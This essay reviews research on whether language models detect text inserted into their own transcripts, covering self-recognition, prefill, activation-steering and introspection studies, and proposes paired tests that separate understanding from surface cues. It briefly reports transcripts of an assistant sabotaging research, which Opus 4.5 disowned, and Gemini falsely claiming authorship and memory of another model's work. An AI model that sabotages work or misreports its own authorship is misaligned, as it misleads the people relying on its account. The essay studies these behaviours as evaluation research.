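A longer transcript offers many more clues to its author. Wang and colleagues had six models complete programming tasks, everyday chats and other jobs with software tools. They then showed each model its own transcripts and those of other models, and asked whether it had generated the assistant's messages. The table gives balanced accuracy for one wording of the question, leaving out GPT-4o mini, which was close to guessing throughout:

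| Model | Programming | Everyday chat | Other jobs with tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% | 52% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 50% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | 52% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 74% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | 50% | 53% |

Opus 4.5 recognized its own programming work but did no better than guessing on chats, and GPT-5.2 did the reverse. A general sense of authorship should carry over from one kind of transcript to another, but these models' ability did not. The wording of the question mattered almost as much as the type of transcript. Opus 4.6's score on programming rose from 54% to 86% when the question included an explanation of how someone might insert text and a list of signs to look for. Without any mention of insertion, most models' scores fell to about 50%.

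Success was one misleading cue for GPT-5.2 and the Gemini model, which were more likely to identify a programming transcript as their own if the work had succeeded. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed to have written a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5, adding "I remember the whole thinking process," though it had no such memory. Opus 4.6 made the opposite error and disowned nearly all the programming transcripts, including most of its own successful ones.

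Formatting was another clue. The researchers' software had accidentally added markup tags to GPT-5.2's messages, and in one explanation Opus 4.5 wrote that it would not put hidden tracking data into its replies. Its attribution rate on chats was 34% with the tags and 10% after the researchers removed them. On programming, the rate was lower with the tags (43%) than without them (51%), but the difference was four transcripts out of 47.

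Opus 4.5 also explained its verdicts in the experiment on preferences. When it disowned inserted reasoning, 97% of its explanations cited an unusual structure, mostly the visible tag that opened the block of reasoning. The researchers had added that tag because text can't be inserted into Opus 4.5's real thinking. But the reasons a model gives for a verdict need not be what produced it, and the tag can hardly be the whole basis for these verdicts, since some of the unaltered replies contained the same tag and Opus 4.5 rarely disowned those.

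These cues also affect the study's most impressive figure. Wang and colleagues showed models 500 transcripts in which an assistant does something seriously wrong, such as sabotaging research, and Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of them. But the researchers had no comparable transcripts of Opus 4.5 misbehaving, so they couldn't measure how often it would wrongly disown its own behaviour. A model that disowned all bad behaviour would score at least as well. On the questions about ethics and character, which did have a control, Opus 4.5 did little better than guessing.

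### Finding the odd turn out

The researchers took 198 conversations from public collections and replaced one assistant turn in each with text from another source, so that they could compare models on identical material. They asked 14 models how likely it was that someone had replaced a given turn. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with a score of 0.80, which means it would give a replaced turn a higher likelihood than an original turn about 80% of the time. GPT-4o and two smaller OpenAI models scored below 0.5, so they tended to give the original turns the higher likelihood.

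The original turns came from the collections, not from the tested models, so the task did not require a model to recognise its own words. The model had to find the turn that didn't match the rest. Which model had supplied the replacement also made little difference.

Models were much worse at identifying which sentences had been inserted. In a casual conversation about crime near an address in Richmond, Virginia, GPT-4o mini had written one long, formal turn with a list of resources. Claude Sonnet 4 gave an 85% chance that this turn came from elsewhere, citing the change of style. When the researchers asked which of the turn's 13 sentences were inserted, Claude picked only the last.

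#### What models do when nobody asks

The researchers then removed the question and had the user ask for more help instead. Every model mentioned a possible insertion in fewer than 1% of its replies, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 did so unprompted.

In a conversation about a Holocaust denier, the researchers replaced one assistant turn with a paragraph about LangChain, a software tool. When asked, Claude Sonnet 4 said it was 100% sure that this turn didn't belong. When the user only asked it to continue, it returned to the real subject without mentioning LangChain. In the conversation about crime, though, it continued in the formal style of the inserted turn, a style it had found suspicious when asked.

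Sonnet 4 could identify the foreign turn in both cases, but the first reply is a silent return and the second follows the inserted text. A model's ability to detect an insertion when asked is therefore weak evidence of what it will do with one in an ordinary conversation. Similarly, models recognised irrelevant thoughts but failed to recover from them.

### A planted word and an earlier state

The models in these tests used only information in the transcript, which another reader could also have used. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes that a process counts as introspection only if it gives a system more reliable information about its own internal states than an outsider could get with the same amount of computation or less. Spotting the odd turn in somebody else's conversation doesn't meet this standard, because the model is an outsider in that case.

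*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tests whether a model uses information an outsider couldn't see to judge whether it intended a word. Lindsey planted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as the model's reply. In the next turn, Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the word as an accident. He then reran the conversation, but added the pattern of internal activity that represents bread at a point before the planted word. This time the model accepted the word as intentional.

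A model doesn't need a memory to recognise words it did not write. As it reads a transcript, the network computes an internal state at every token, including the tokens just before the reply, where it would have been preparing its own answer. When Lindsey altered those states but kept the text the same, the model's verdict on whether the words were its own changed, so the change must have come from inside the network.

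Lindsey concludes that the model consults its earlier activity to decide whether it was responsible for a word, much as a person might check what they had meant to say. He sets four conditions for this kind of awareness:

- The model's report about its internal state has to be accurate.
- The report has to depend on that state, so that a different state would lead to a different report.
- The influence has to be internal, and not pass through text that the model has already written.
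- The model has to represent the state as a state of its own, instead of merely putting it into words.

The experiment gives good evidence for the second and third. Lindsey acknowledges that he has not demonstrated the fourth directly. The first is harder to apply here, because after the alteration the model said that it had meant to write "bread". That may be an accurate report of its altered state, but somebody else had planted the word.

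A less demanding explanation is that the added pattern made "bread" fit the context, much as an earlier mention of baking would have. That could make the model less likely to disown the word without it consulting anything like an intention. Lindsey allows that the mechanisms "could still be rather shallow and narrowly specialized", and stresses that introspection fails more often than it succeeds in these models. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, both from 2025, showed the effect most strongly.

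### Comparing the answer with the plan

*From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) extended this work using Llama 3.1 70B, whose internal activity researchers can inspect. The study used pairs of requests such as "Think of a food" and "Describe haggis". Chat models tend to settle on a topic before they write the first word of a reply. Given the open request 50 times, the model chose from a narrow range of foods, while the same model before its training as an assistant chose from a much wider range.

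The researchers instructed the model to answer and then report whether someone had written the start of its answer. When they began its reply to the open request with "Haggis is", it usually reported correctly that someone had. As a model writes, it stores the results of its computations on earlier tokens and uses them at each step. In a further test, after the model had finished its answer, the researchers replaced the stored results for the user's message with those from the paired request. They left the text and the stored results for the answer unchanged.

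With the results from "Describe haggis" in place, the model no longer reported that someone had written "Haggis is". The researchers tested this replacement on five subjects where short openings reliably triggered detection. The probability of answering "prefilled" fell from between 56% and 99% to below 1% on four subjects and 16% on the fifth. When the model had chosen its own topic, the replacement could also make it report an insertion that had never happened. This occurred for all eight subjects tested, at one or more points of intervention.

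Asvin G. and Lindsey take this to mean that the network stores its intention at the user's message and compares the answer with it. The swap alone doesn't establish this, because it replaces the network's record of what the user asked for. The model might only be checking whether the answer fits "Describe haggis", as only an answer about haggis would. But without the swap, the model detected "Haggis is" even though haggis fits "Think of a food" as well as any other dish. It didn't disown foods it had chosen itself, so something must distinguish the foods it would have chosen from those it wouldn't, and a stored plan is a reasonable candidate.

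The swap worked even when the researchers made it just before the model gave its verdict, so the model seems to make the comparison only when it has to report. This would help explain why models that can identify inserted turns almost never mention them unprompted, although the evidence comes from one model and simple requests.

#### A second kind of recognition

The same study found that models react to their own text even when nobody asks about it. Asvin G. and Lindsey had five chat models read answers to the same 20 questions and measured how widely each model spread its predictions for the next token. Each model's predictions were most concentrated when it read its own answers. The effect was close to zero in models of about 2 billion parameters and largest in those of about 70 billion.

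They trace part of this to an internal signal of surprise, which tracks how unlikely the latest token was under the model's previous prediction. When they pushed the network's activity towards high surprise, its predictions spread across more possible tokens. A model doesn't need an idea of itself for this, because its own text contains few surprises and it predicts more confidently after unsurprising text.

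In Llama 3.1 70B, the verdict about authorship apparently doesn't use this signal. The researchers split the effect of the swap into the part along the network's directions for surprise and spread of predictions, and the remainder. The first part left the verdict unchanged, and the remainder reproduced the whole effect. So a model can react to a foreign text through one mechanism and report on it through another, which fits the weak link between resistance and detection in the preference tests.

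### An alarm without content

Any access models have to their internal states may be very limited. In another experiment, Lindsey added the pattern for a concept to a model's internal activity and asked whether it detected an injected thought. Under the best settings, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, before they had written anything that could have revealed it.

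Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated this experiment at length in large open models. They asked whether a model detects the injection through direct access to its own state or infers it from something else, such as how odd the situation seems. The models could detect that something unusual had happened even when they couldn't reliably identify what it was. When they named a concept, they tended to make up a common, concrete one.

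This result is what one would expect if a mechanism detected a disturbance but not its content, and the model then guessed the content. It shows that a correct report that something is wrong can come from inside the network without any grasp of what is wrong. The planted word is a different task, though, and there the match between the pattern and the word did matter.

A model that can only detect text it did not write might object to "17 × 24 = 428" and just as strongly to the correct answer, 408, in an unusual format. It would still have to do the multiplication to find out which line is wrong. Opus 4.5 showed the same weakness on preferences, where a change of style made it disown arguments for the option it already preferred.

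## Tests that would tell understanding from surface cues

An experimenter can rarely tell from a single reply whether a model responded to the content of a conversation history or to a surface cue. To find out, the experimenter needs conversations in which the two would lead to different replies.

### How much a recovery counts

A recovery supports the understanding hypothesis only to the extent that it is more likely if the model responds to content than if it uses a surface heuristic. Bayes' rule makes this exact. Let U be the hypothesis that the model responds to content, H the hypothesis that it uses a surface heuristic, and R the result of a test. Then

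P(U | R) / P(H | R) = P(U) / P(H) × P(R | U) / P(R | H)

The left side is the odds of U against H after the test, and the first fraction on the right is the odds before it. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, measures how strong the evidence is.

Suppose someone starts with even odds that a model responds to content rather than using a heuristic. In an easy test, the model would recover with probability 0.8 if it responds to content and 0.6 if it uses a heuristic, so a recovery shifts the odds only to 4:3. In a harder test, the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.1, so a recovery shifts the odds to 7:1. The harder test is far more informative, even though a model that responds to content would fail it more often. A failure would shift the odds to 1:2 in the easy test and 1:3 in the harder one. These probabilities are made up, and in practice people will disagree about them, but the formula at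 least helps identify where they disagree.

Multiplying the ratios from many tests is valid only if the tests are independent. Ten independent recoveries at 4:3 each would give a combined ratio of about 18:1. But if all ten transcripts share an odd layout, a model that reacts to the layout will recover in all ten, and the last nine results add almost no evidence.

Additional tests provide more evidence when they target different heuristics. Suppose a model that recovers without responding to content uses one of five equally likely heuristics: giving a default answer, ignoring the history, detecting an odd style, repeating a learned correction phrase or following a signal from the user. Suppose also that each heuristic fails only the test designed against it, while a model that responds to content passes every test. If the two explanations start at even odds, passing one test moves the odds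 to 5:4 in favor of responding to content. Passing another test of the same heuristic leaves the odds at 5:4, but passing tests of four different heuristics raises them to 5:1.

### The same figure as an error and as an instruction

A model that always rejects 428 will score perfectly on transcripts in which 428 is wrong. So each corrupted history needs a matching history in which the model should use 428.

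Two conversations each contain an assistant turn that reads "17 × 24 = 428". In the corrupted one, the user asks for 17 × 24, plus 10, and the right answer is 418. In the other, the user first writes "for this exercise, treat the product as 428", so the right answer is 438. A model that relies on a memorized product answers 418 both times.

Psychologists have a measure for results like these, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general readiness to say yes or no. Here it is

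d′ = z(share of corrupted figures rejected) − z(share of legitimate figures rejected)

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is about 1.28 and z(10%) is about −1.28. A model that rejects 90% of the corrupted figures and 85% of the legitimate ones has a d′ of about 0.25. A model that rejects 90% of the corrupted figures and 10% of the legitimate ones has a d′ of about 2.6. An evaluator who used only corrupted histories would rate the two models equal.

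A high d′ shows that the model distinguishes the two kinds of conversation, but not how. It might have learned to comply whenever it sees "for this exercise". To test for that, a third version has the user write "for this exercise, I got 428 as well", and the right answer is again 418.

#### A study of fair and unfair challenges

Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) came close to a paired test in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude*. They gave five models 2,511 mathematics problems that have an answer and 2,600 that don't. After each reply, the user asked "Are you sure?", asked whether that answer was correct, or suggested that the answer should be 36. The user sent these messages whether the model had been right or wrong, so the same challenge was sometimes fair and sometimes misleading.

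For three of the models, the published ranges across the three challenges allow a rough d′ on the problems with an answer, counting an abandoned answer as a rejected one:

| Model | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 99.2–99.5% | 71.6–73.1% | 1.8–2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0–98.3% | 56.9–58.8% | 1.8–1.9 |
| Phi-4 | 97.0–99.7% | 75.0–82.1% | 1.0–2.1 |

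GPT-4o tended to keep its answers, but it was much more likely to keep right answers than wrong ones. A DeepSeek model changed its answers more readily. It corrected 62–70% of its wrong answers, far more than the models in the table, and would have ranked first on corrections alone. But it also abandoned 31–43% of its right answers.

The values of d′ probably overstate how well the models tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Their wrong answers come from problems they find hard, and a second attempt at a hard problem often produces a different number whether or not the model has noticed a mistake. GPT-4o abandoned more than a quarter of its wrong answers, but correct repairs made up only about 5–10%, so it usually replaced one wrong number with another. The samples of wrong answers are also small. Claude initially got 98% of the solvable problems right, leaving only about 50 wrong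 answers. A stricter experiment would plant a right and a wrong answer to the same problem, so that difficulty could not explain any difference in how the model responded to them.

When the user proposed 36, Claude still kept 98% of its right answers on the solvable problems, but on the unsolvable ones it answered 36 in 1,127 cases, about 200 times as often as after the other two challenges. Claude apparently resisted the suggestion when it had its own answer to compare it with, and otherwise often accepted it. Lachenmaier and colleagues' description of Claude as a model that second-guesses itself too much fits only the unsolvable problems.

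Those problems are also an example of detection without recovery. One of them asks how many crayons Faye has if each of her rows contains −6 crayons. All five models gave an inappropriate answer, usually a number, to more than half of the unsolvable problems. Yet 42–70% of those replies, depending on the model, included a remark that something was wrong with the question. These percentages are approximate because they come from a simple classifier that was right about 75% of the time.

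### More versions of one multiplication

The stipulation about 428 exposes a model that relies on a default. A model that ignores assistant turns would pass, however, because the stipulation is in the user's message. Each of the other routes needs its own change to the conversation:

| Change to the conversation | Example | Route it tests for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Make the figure legitimate | "Treat the product as 428" | Default answer |
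| Keep the style and change the content | The assistant turn says 408 instead of 428 | Learned correction phrase |
| Keep the content and change the style | 428 in the model's usual layout, then in a strange one | Odd style or format |
| Move the line to another speaker | The user, or a colleague whom the user quotes, says 428 | Ignoring the history, in part |
| Use a new problem | A rule that the assistant and user invented earlier | Default answer, ignoring the history |
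| Ask something that depends on the repair | How much to refund a customer billed with the old figure | Learned correction phrase |
| Change the last message | A plain request, then "Are you sure?" | Signal from the user |

#### Style and content

To test whether a model corrects itself out of habit, the experimenter puts either 408 (correct) or 428 (wrong) in the same place and style, and compares how often the model writes "Wait" or recalculates. A habit would produce the same rate after both. Tsui's experiment with "Wait" lacked this comparison. The model may reasonably recheck a correct line sometimes, so the test checks whether it does this less often than with a wrong line and whether it keeps 408 afterwards.

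A complementary test keeps the figure at 428 and changes the style. If the model rejects 428 in capital letters but accepts it in its own usual layout, the capitals caused the recovery. The experimenter should score the final number separately from any remark about authorship, because in the Claude models that Wang and colleagues tested, style mainly affected the remarks.

#### Who says it

Moving the line to another speaker shows whether the model responds to the claim or to its source. A model that accepts claims from users but not from earlier assistant turns would recover only when the line appears under the assistant's label. Tsui's blind spot is the reverse pattern. A third speaker separates the claim from both the user and the assistant. For example, the user might write "my colleague left a note saying 17 × 24 = 428" and ask for the product plus 10.

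Sensible people give more weight to some sources than to others, so a test shouldn't require the model to treat all speakers exactly alike. But the source should hardly matter for a multiplication that the model can easily do itself.

#### A problem with no default answer

Larger numbers make memorization less likely, but an invented operation rules out a memorized answer almost completely. Suppose the user asks the assistant to make up a rule, and an early assistant turn defines *a* ◇ *b* as *a* × *b* + *a*. A later assistant turn says that 17 ◇ 24 = 428. The correct value is 408 + 17 = 425, so when the user asks for (17 ◇ 24) + 10, the right answer is 435.

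A model can't have a stored answer for an operation that did not exist before the conversation. It also can't succeed by ignoring the assistant's turns, because one of them contains the definition. It has to use that turn and reject the other. The experimenter can then reverse the roles of the two turns by having the user redefine the operation so that 428 becomes correct, for example as *a* × *b* + 20.

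A test can also use a new kind of error. Training text contains many corrections of common slips, such as a forgotten carry, but is unlikely to contain any corrections of a misapplied ◇.

#### Questions that come later

If the model has really replaced 428 with 408, it should use 408 in the rest of the conversation. Suppose the user later asks for 18 × 24, starting from the product they already have. A model that has adopted 408 adds 24 and gets 432, while one that wrote "sorry, that was wrong" but then went back to 428 gets 452.

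The refund question in the table requires more. If the user has billed a customer $428 for 17 items at $24 each, the model has to subtract the correct total, $408, from the amount billed to get the $20 refund. It has to keep track of 428 as the mistaken amount, which is close to the contrast between belief and fact that Davidson required. The answer is still only evidence of what the model can do when asked. The model may have ignored 428 when it first replied and compared the two figures only once the user mentioned a refund.

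### Scoring all the versions together

A model could have a high average score on most of these tests and still fail at least one version of nearly every problem. In *PRAGWORLD*, Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues (2026) used a score that reveals such failures. They changed a few words at a time in short conversations between two people. In one, a speaker asks whether Noah left oranges in the garage, and the reply changes from "he didn't" to "he did". Other changes swapped objects, altered quantities, or replaced "all" with "some". The model then answered a yes-or-no question about the conversation.

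The researchers' "robust accuracy" counts a conversation as correct only if the model answers correctly for the original and every altered version. On the conversations they altered by hand, GPT-3.5 answered 71.4% of the originals and 70.9% of the altered versions correctly, but its robust accuracy was only 42.9%. The best models in the study, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, reached 49%.

Robust accuracy falls automatically as the number of versions grows, so the drop looks worse than it is. If GPT-3.5 had a 71% chance of answering each version correctly, independently of the others, and each conversation had four altered versions, its robust accuracy would be 0.71⁵, or about 18%. The actual figure is 43%, which means that its successes and failures clustered in particular conversations. Still, in most conversations GPT-3.5's answers did not stay correct under small changes of wording, as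 functional understanding would require.

The results also show why an evaluator should separate ability from a preference for one answer. GPT-3.5 was right 93.7% of the time when the answer was "no" and 52.7% when it was "yes". Llama 3.2 1B said "no" to almost everything, so it was right 96% of the time when the answer was "no" and 11% when it was "yes". If a "yes" counts as a detection, d′, a measure of how well a model tells the two cases apart regardless of which answer it favors, is about 1.6 for GPT-3.5 and 0.5 for Llama 3.2 1B.

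Vashistha and colleagues tested only half of what recovery requires, because each change to their conversations creates new facts for the model to follow and none introduces an error to reject. The models they tested are also old and mostly small. The scoring rule can still be applied to corrupted histories. Under it, a model would get credit for 17 × 24 only if it rejected 428 in every style and under every label, accepted 408 and followed the stipulation.

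### When a test made for people works for a model

People would normally need far fewer tests, because the abilities being tested usually occur together in people. If a pupil says "that should be 408, not 428", a teacher will assume that the pupil can multiply, has noticed the mistake and won't use 428 in the next line.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain when correct answers to a few questions show that someone understands a concept. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels every relevant example as valid or invalid, and write *f*\* for the correct interpretation. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, for example, will make the same mistake in every haiku. An examiner can therefore choose a small "keystone"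 set of questions that nobody with one of the usual human misunderstandings could answer entirely correctly. If *f* is a human interpretation and agrees with *f*\* on the keystone set, then *f* = *f*\*.

That guarantee covers only human misunderstandings. If models can misunderstand a concept in other ways, a model might answer every keystone question correctly and still misinterpret the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a potemkin. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains the ABAB rhyme scheme, fails to write a verse that follows it, and then seems to recognize that the verse doesn't rhyme.

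Researchers tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they failed 40% of the tasks that asked for an example and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. They also got about 27% of the classification answers wrong, which is 55% of the error rate expected from guessing. Requiring a few correct classifications as well as a correct definition made this test of understanding only slightly more reliable.

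In another test, the researchers had a model write an example or a non-example of a concept and then asked it, in a separate conversation, which one it had written. On a scale where 0 means perfect agreement and 1 means guessing, the average score was 0.22, but GPT-4o scored 0.64, which means it disagreed with itself in about a third of cases. A consistent misunderstanding would not produce these disagreements, so GPT-4o must have applied the concepts differently in the two tasks.

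The comparison with people is the weakest part of the argument. Mancoridis and colleagues claim that people who understood the concepts would not make these mistakes, but they support this with examples and don't report how a group of people did on the same tasks. Many students can recite a definition they can't apply. But the framework doesn't depend on exactly how often people make these mistakes. It shows that a correction can be good evidence of understanding in a pupil but weak evidence in a model, because a pupil who can make the correction tends to have related abilities that the model may lack.

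Zimmerman and colleagues found that their models did well on established tests of reasoning and language but struggled with the invented languages. They think the more likely reason is that many benchmarks haven't been shown to require the ability they are meant to test. The same doubt applies to a collection of corrupted histories in which every error looks odd.

### Looking for the comparison inside the network

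An experimenter with access to the model's weights can more directly test the premise that the model abandons 428 because it registers the figure as wrong.

One test is to run the model on two transcripts that differ only in the product, which is wrong in one (428) and correct in the other (408), and copy the internal state at the product from the 408 run into the 428 run. If the model then stops objecting, its objection depended on how the network represents that figure. But the copying might disturb the network enough to stop any objection, so the test needs controls. The model should still object when the copied state comes from a transcript with 438, which is also wrong, or from one with 428 that differs in style.

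Vashistha and colleagues used a similar method on small models. They copied the states of one layer at a time from an altered conversation into the original and measured the change in the model's confidence. In a fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini, copying had little effect up to layer 16 and a large effect at layer 17. This suggests that the alteration starts to influence the answer there, but the researchers showed this only for selected examples.

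Vashistha and colleagues also switched off part of each layer in turn. Accuracy in the original Phi-3.5-mini fell when they did this to layer 2, 9 or 16 and rose when they did it to any of seven others, including 5, 6 and 7. They call those seven layers harmful and suggest that they contain shortcuts or misleading signals. The result doesn't establish that, because accuracy would also rise if the model said "no" too often and the part switched off had been pushing it towards "no". To identify a shortcut, an experimenter would have to name the cue, change it in the text and show that the layer responds to it.

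Interventions on the network have other limits. Several mechanisms can do the same job, so a recovery may survive the removal of a component that contributed to it. When McKenzie and colleagues disabled 26 features that contributed to Llama 3.3 70B's restarts, most of the restarts still occurred. A recovery may also disappear only because the researchers damaged the network. And swapping 428 for 408 can't distinguish a model that multiplies from one that has stored the product, so the invented operation is useful here too.

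Unlike replies, a successful set of interventions would still provide direct evidence of the internal conflict that Bickhard's account of error detection requires.

### What outsiders can test on closed models

Only the company that owns a closed model can examine its internal activity, and outsiders increasingly can't interrupt its answers. Anthropic, for example, no longer accepts prefills for its newer models. On OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies, Wang and colleagues found 22 models that allowed the editing they needed, but only eight of those had enough stable preferences for the main experiment.

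Most of the tests on 17 × 24 can still be run when a provider doesn't let users prefill the model's answer, because the error is in an earlier turn or in the user's message. Tests that corrupt the reasoning halfway through an answer need a prefill, so they can't be run. Providers change their rules between model generations, so a result that needed a prefill may be impossible to repeat on the next model.

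Even when experimenters can edit the conversation, a model that recognizes an inserted turn may be reacting to the editing itself. Wang and colleagues recommend making the inserted text more realistic and reporting detection and resistance separately. Experimenters can also avoid editing by asking the same question many times and keeping the conversations in which the model made the mistake itself. If a model gets a multiplication problem wrong once in 100 attempts, 1,000 attempts yield about ten genuine errors on a problem it can usually solve. This is slow, but it removes the unfamiliar style and the need for editing access. It also partly avoids the bias toward hard problems that affects most studies of models' own mistakes.

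### Can a cleverer heuristic always explain the result?

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out the answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans could answer only when he could see someone who knew the answer. As the taps approached the right number, the questioner unknowingly gave a signal, a slight change in posture, and Hans stopped.

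Pfungst's explanation was testable because it predicted when Hans would fail. A sceptic about language models could object more generally that, however many cues an experimenter removes, the model might be using another cue that nobody has thought of, or a more complicated rule about cues.

Researchers who study animals have argued for decades about how to tell understanding from surface cues. In what *Vicarious representation* describes as the key experiment, a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee compete for two pieces of food. Both can see one piece, but only the subordinate can see the other. The subordinate strongly prefers the piece that its rival can't see. It may know what the dominant chimpanzee sees, or it may have learned that dominant animals take food in their line of gaze.

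Penn and Povinelli (2007) pressed the second possibility in *On the lack of evidence that non-human animals possess anything remotely resembling…*. Halina (2015) reconstructs the reasoning in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals* as follows. An animal can't perceive another's mind directly. It has to infer from something observable, such as open eyes, that the other animal sees the food, and then that the other will take it. But an animal that knows both steps also knows that another animal with open eyes will take the food. A rule that links the observable cue directly to the other's action, without the mental state, therefore explains the animal's behaviour equally well in any experiment.

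Halina replies that if this argument were sound, it would count against every scientific theory that refers to something unobservable. As the philosopher Carl Hempel pointed out in 1958, whenever a theory uses something unobservable to connect two observations, somebody can replace it with a rule that connects the observations directly.

Halina's positive argument relies on a collection of experiments. Chimpanzees treat a rival as unable to see food when the rival faces away, has its eyes closed or is behind an opaque barrier. These situations share no observable feature, only the fact that the rival can't see the food. If a sceptic found an observable feature they share, it would undermine her conclusion. Halina adds, following Fletcher and Carruthers, that the sceptics' rules account for new findings only after researchers have made them.

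*Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* (2016) identifies a proposal by Andrew Whiten as the best candidate for a criterion that both sides could accept. Whiten proposes that an animal reads minds if it sorts very different situations into one class because of the hidden state they share. Counting the rules needed with and without such a shared class supports this idea. Suppose a wrong product in the conversation history can appear in six forms and affect the answers to five later questions. Linking each form directly to each answer would take 30 rules. A system that first judges the line to be wrong needs only 11 links, six into that judgement and five out of it. In a single experiment, however, simplicity can favour the rule without the mental state, because it has one fewer step, as *Snipping or Editing* explains.

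A language model can store far more rules than a chimpanzee, so counting rules is weaker evidence in its case. But the main reply still applies. The sceptic's heuristic would have to calculate the right value and compare it with the one in the transcript if it is to reject 428 in every style, under every label and in every language, accept 408, follow stipulations and handle an operation that the assistant has just invented. A heuristic that does this responds to more than wording, style, format or position, and it does what functional understanding requires.

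Under Bayes' rule, a heuristic explanation also loses support if its defenders keep revising it to fit the results. Four pass-or-fail tests have 16 possible outcomes, and an explanation that fits all of them equally well gives each a probability of 1/16. If the understanding hypothesis gives four passes a probability of 0.7, four passes favour it by about 11 to 1. A sceptic can avoid this by naming a cue and saying beforehand which test a model relying on it will fail, as Pfungst did.

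People who argue that the model understands also need to say in advance which failures would count against their hypothesis. If they count every recovery as understanding and blame every failure on something overriding the model's knowledge, their hypothesis also fits all 16 outcomes. Research on animals shows that such tests can produce positive or negative results. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers to infer others' visual access* (2024) reports a negative result of this kind in its title.

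Even a perfect record would leave one ambiguity. *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading* points out that researchers disagree about what it takes to represent one thing rather than another that always accompanies it. A model that rejects 428 might represent the line as false, or only as different from its own figure. If the model's own calculation is wrong, a line can be true and still differ from that figure. The model will then reject a correct line, as will a person who miscalculates.
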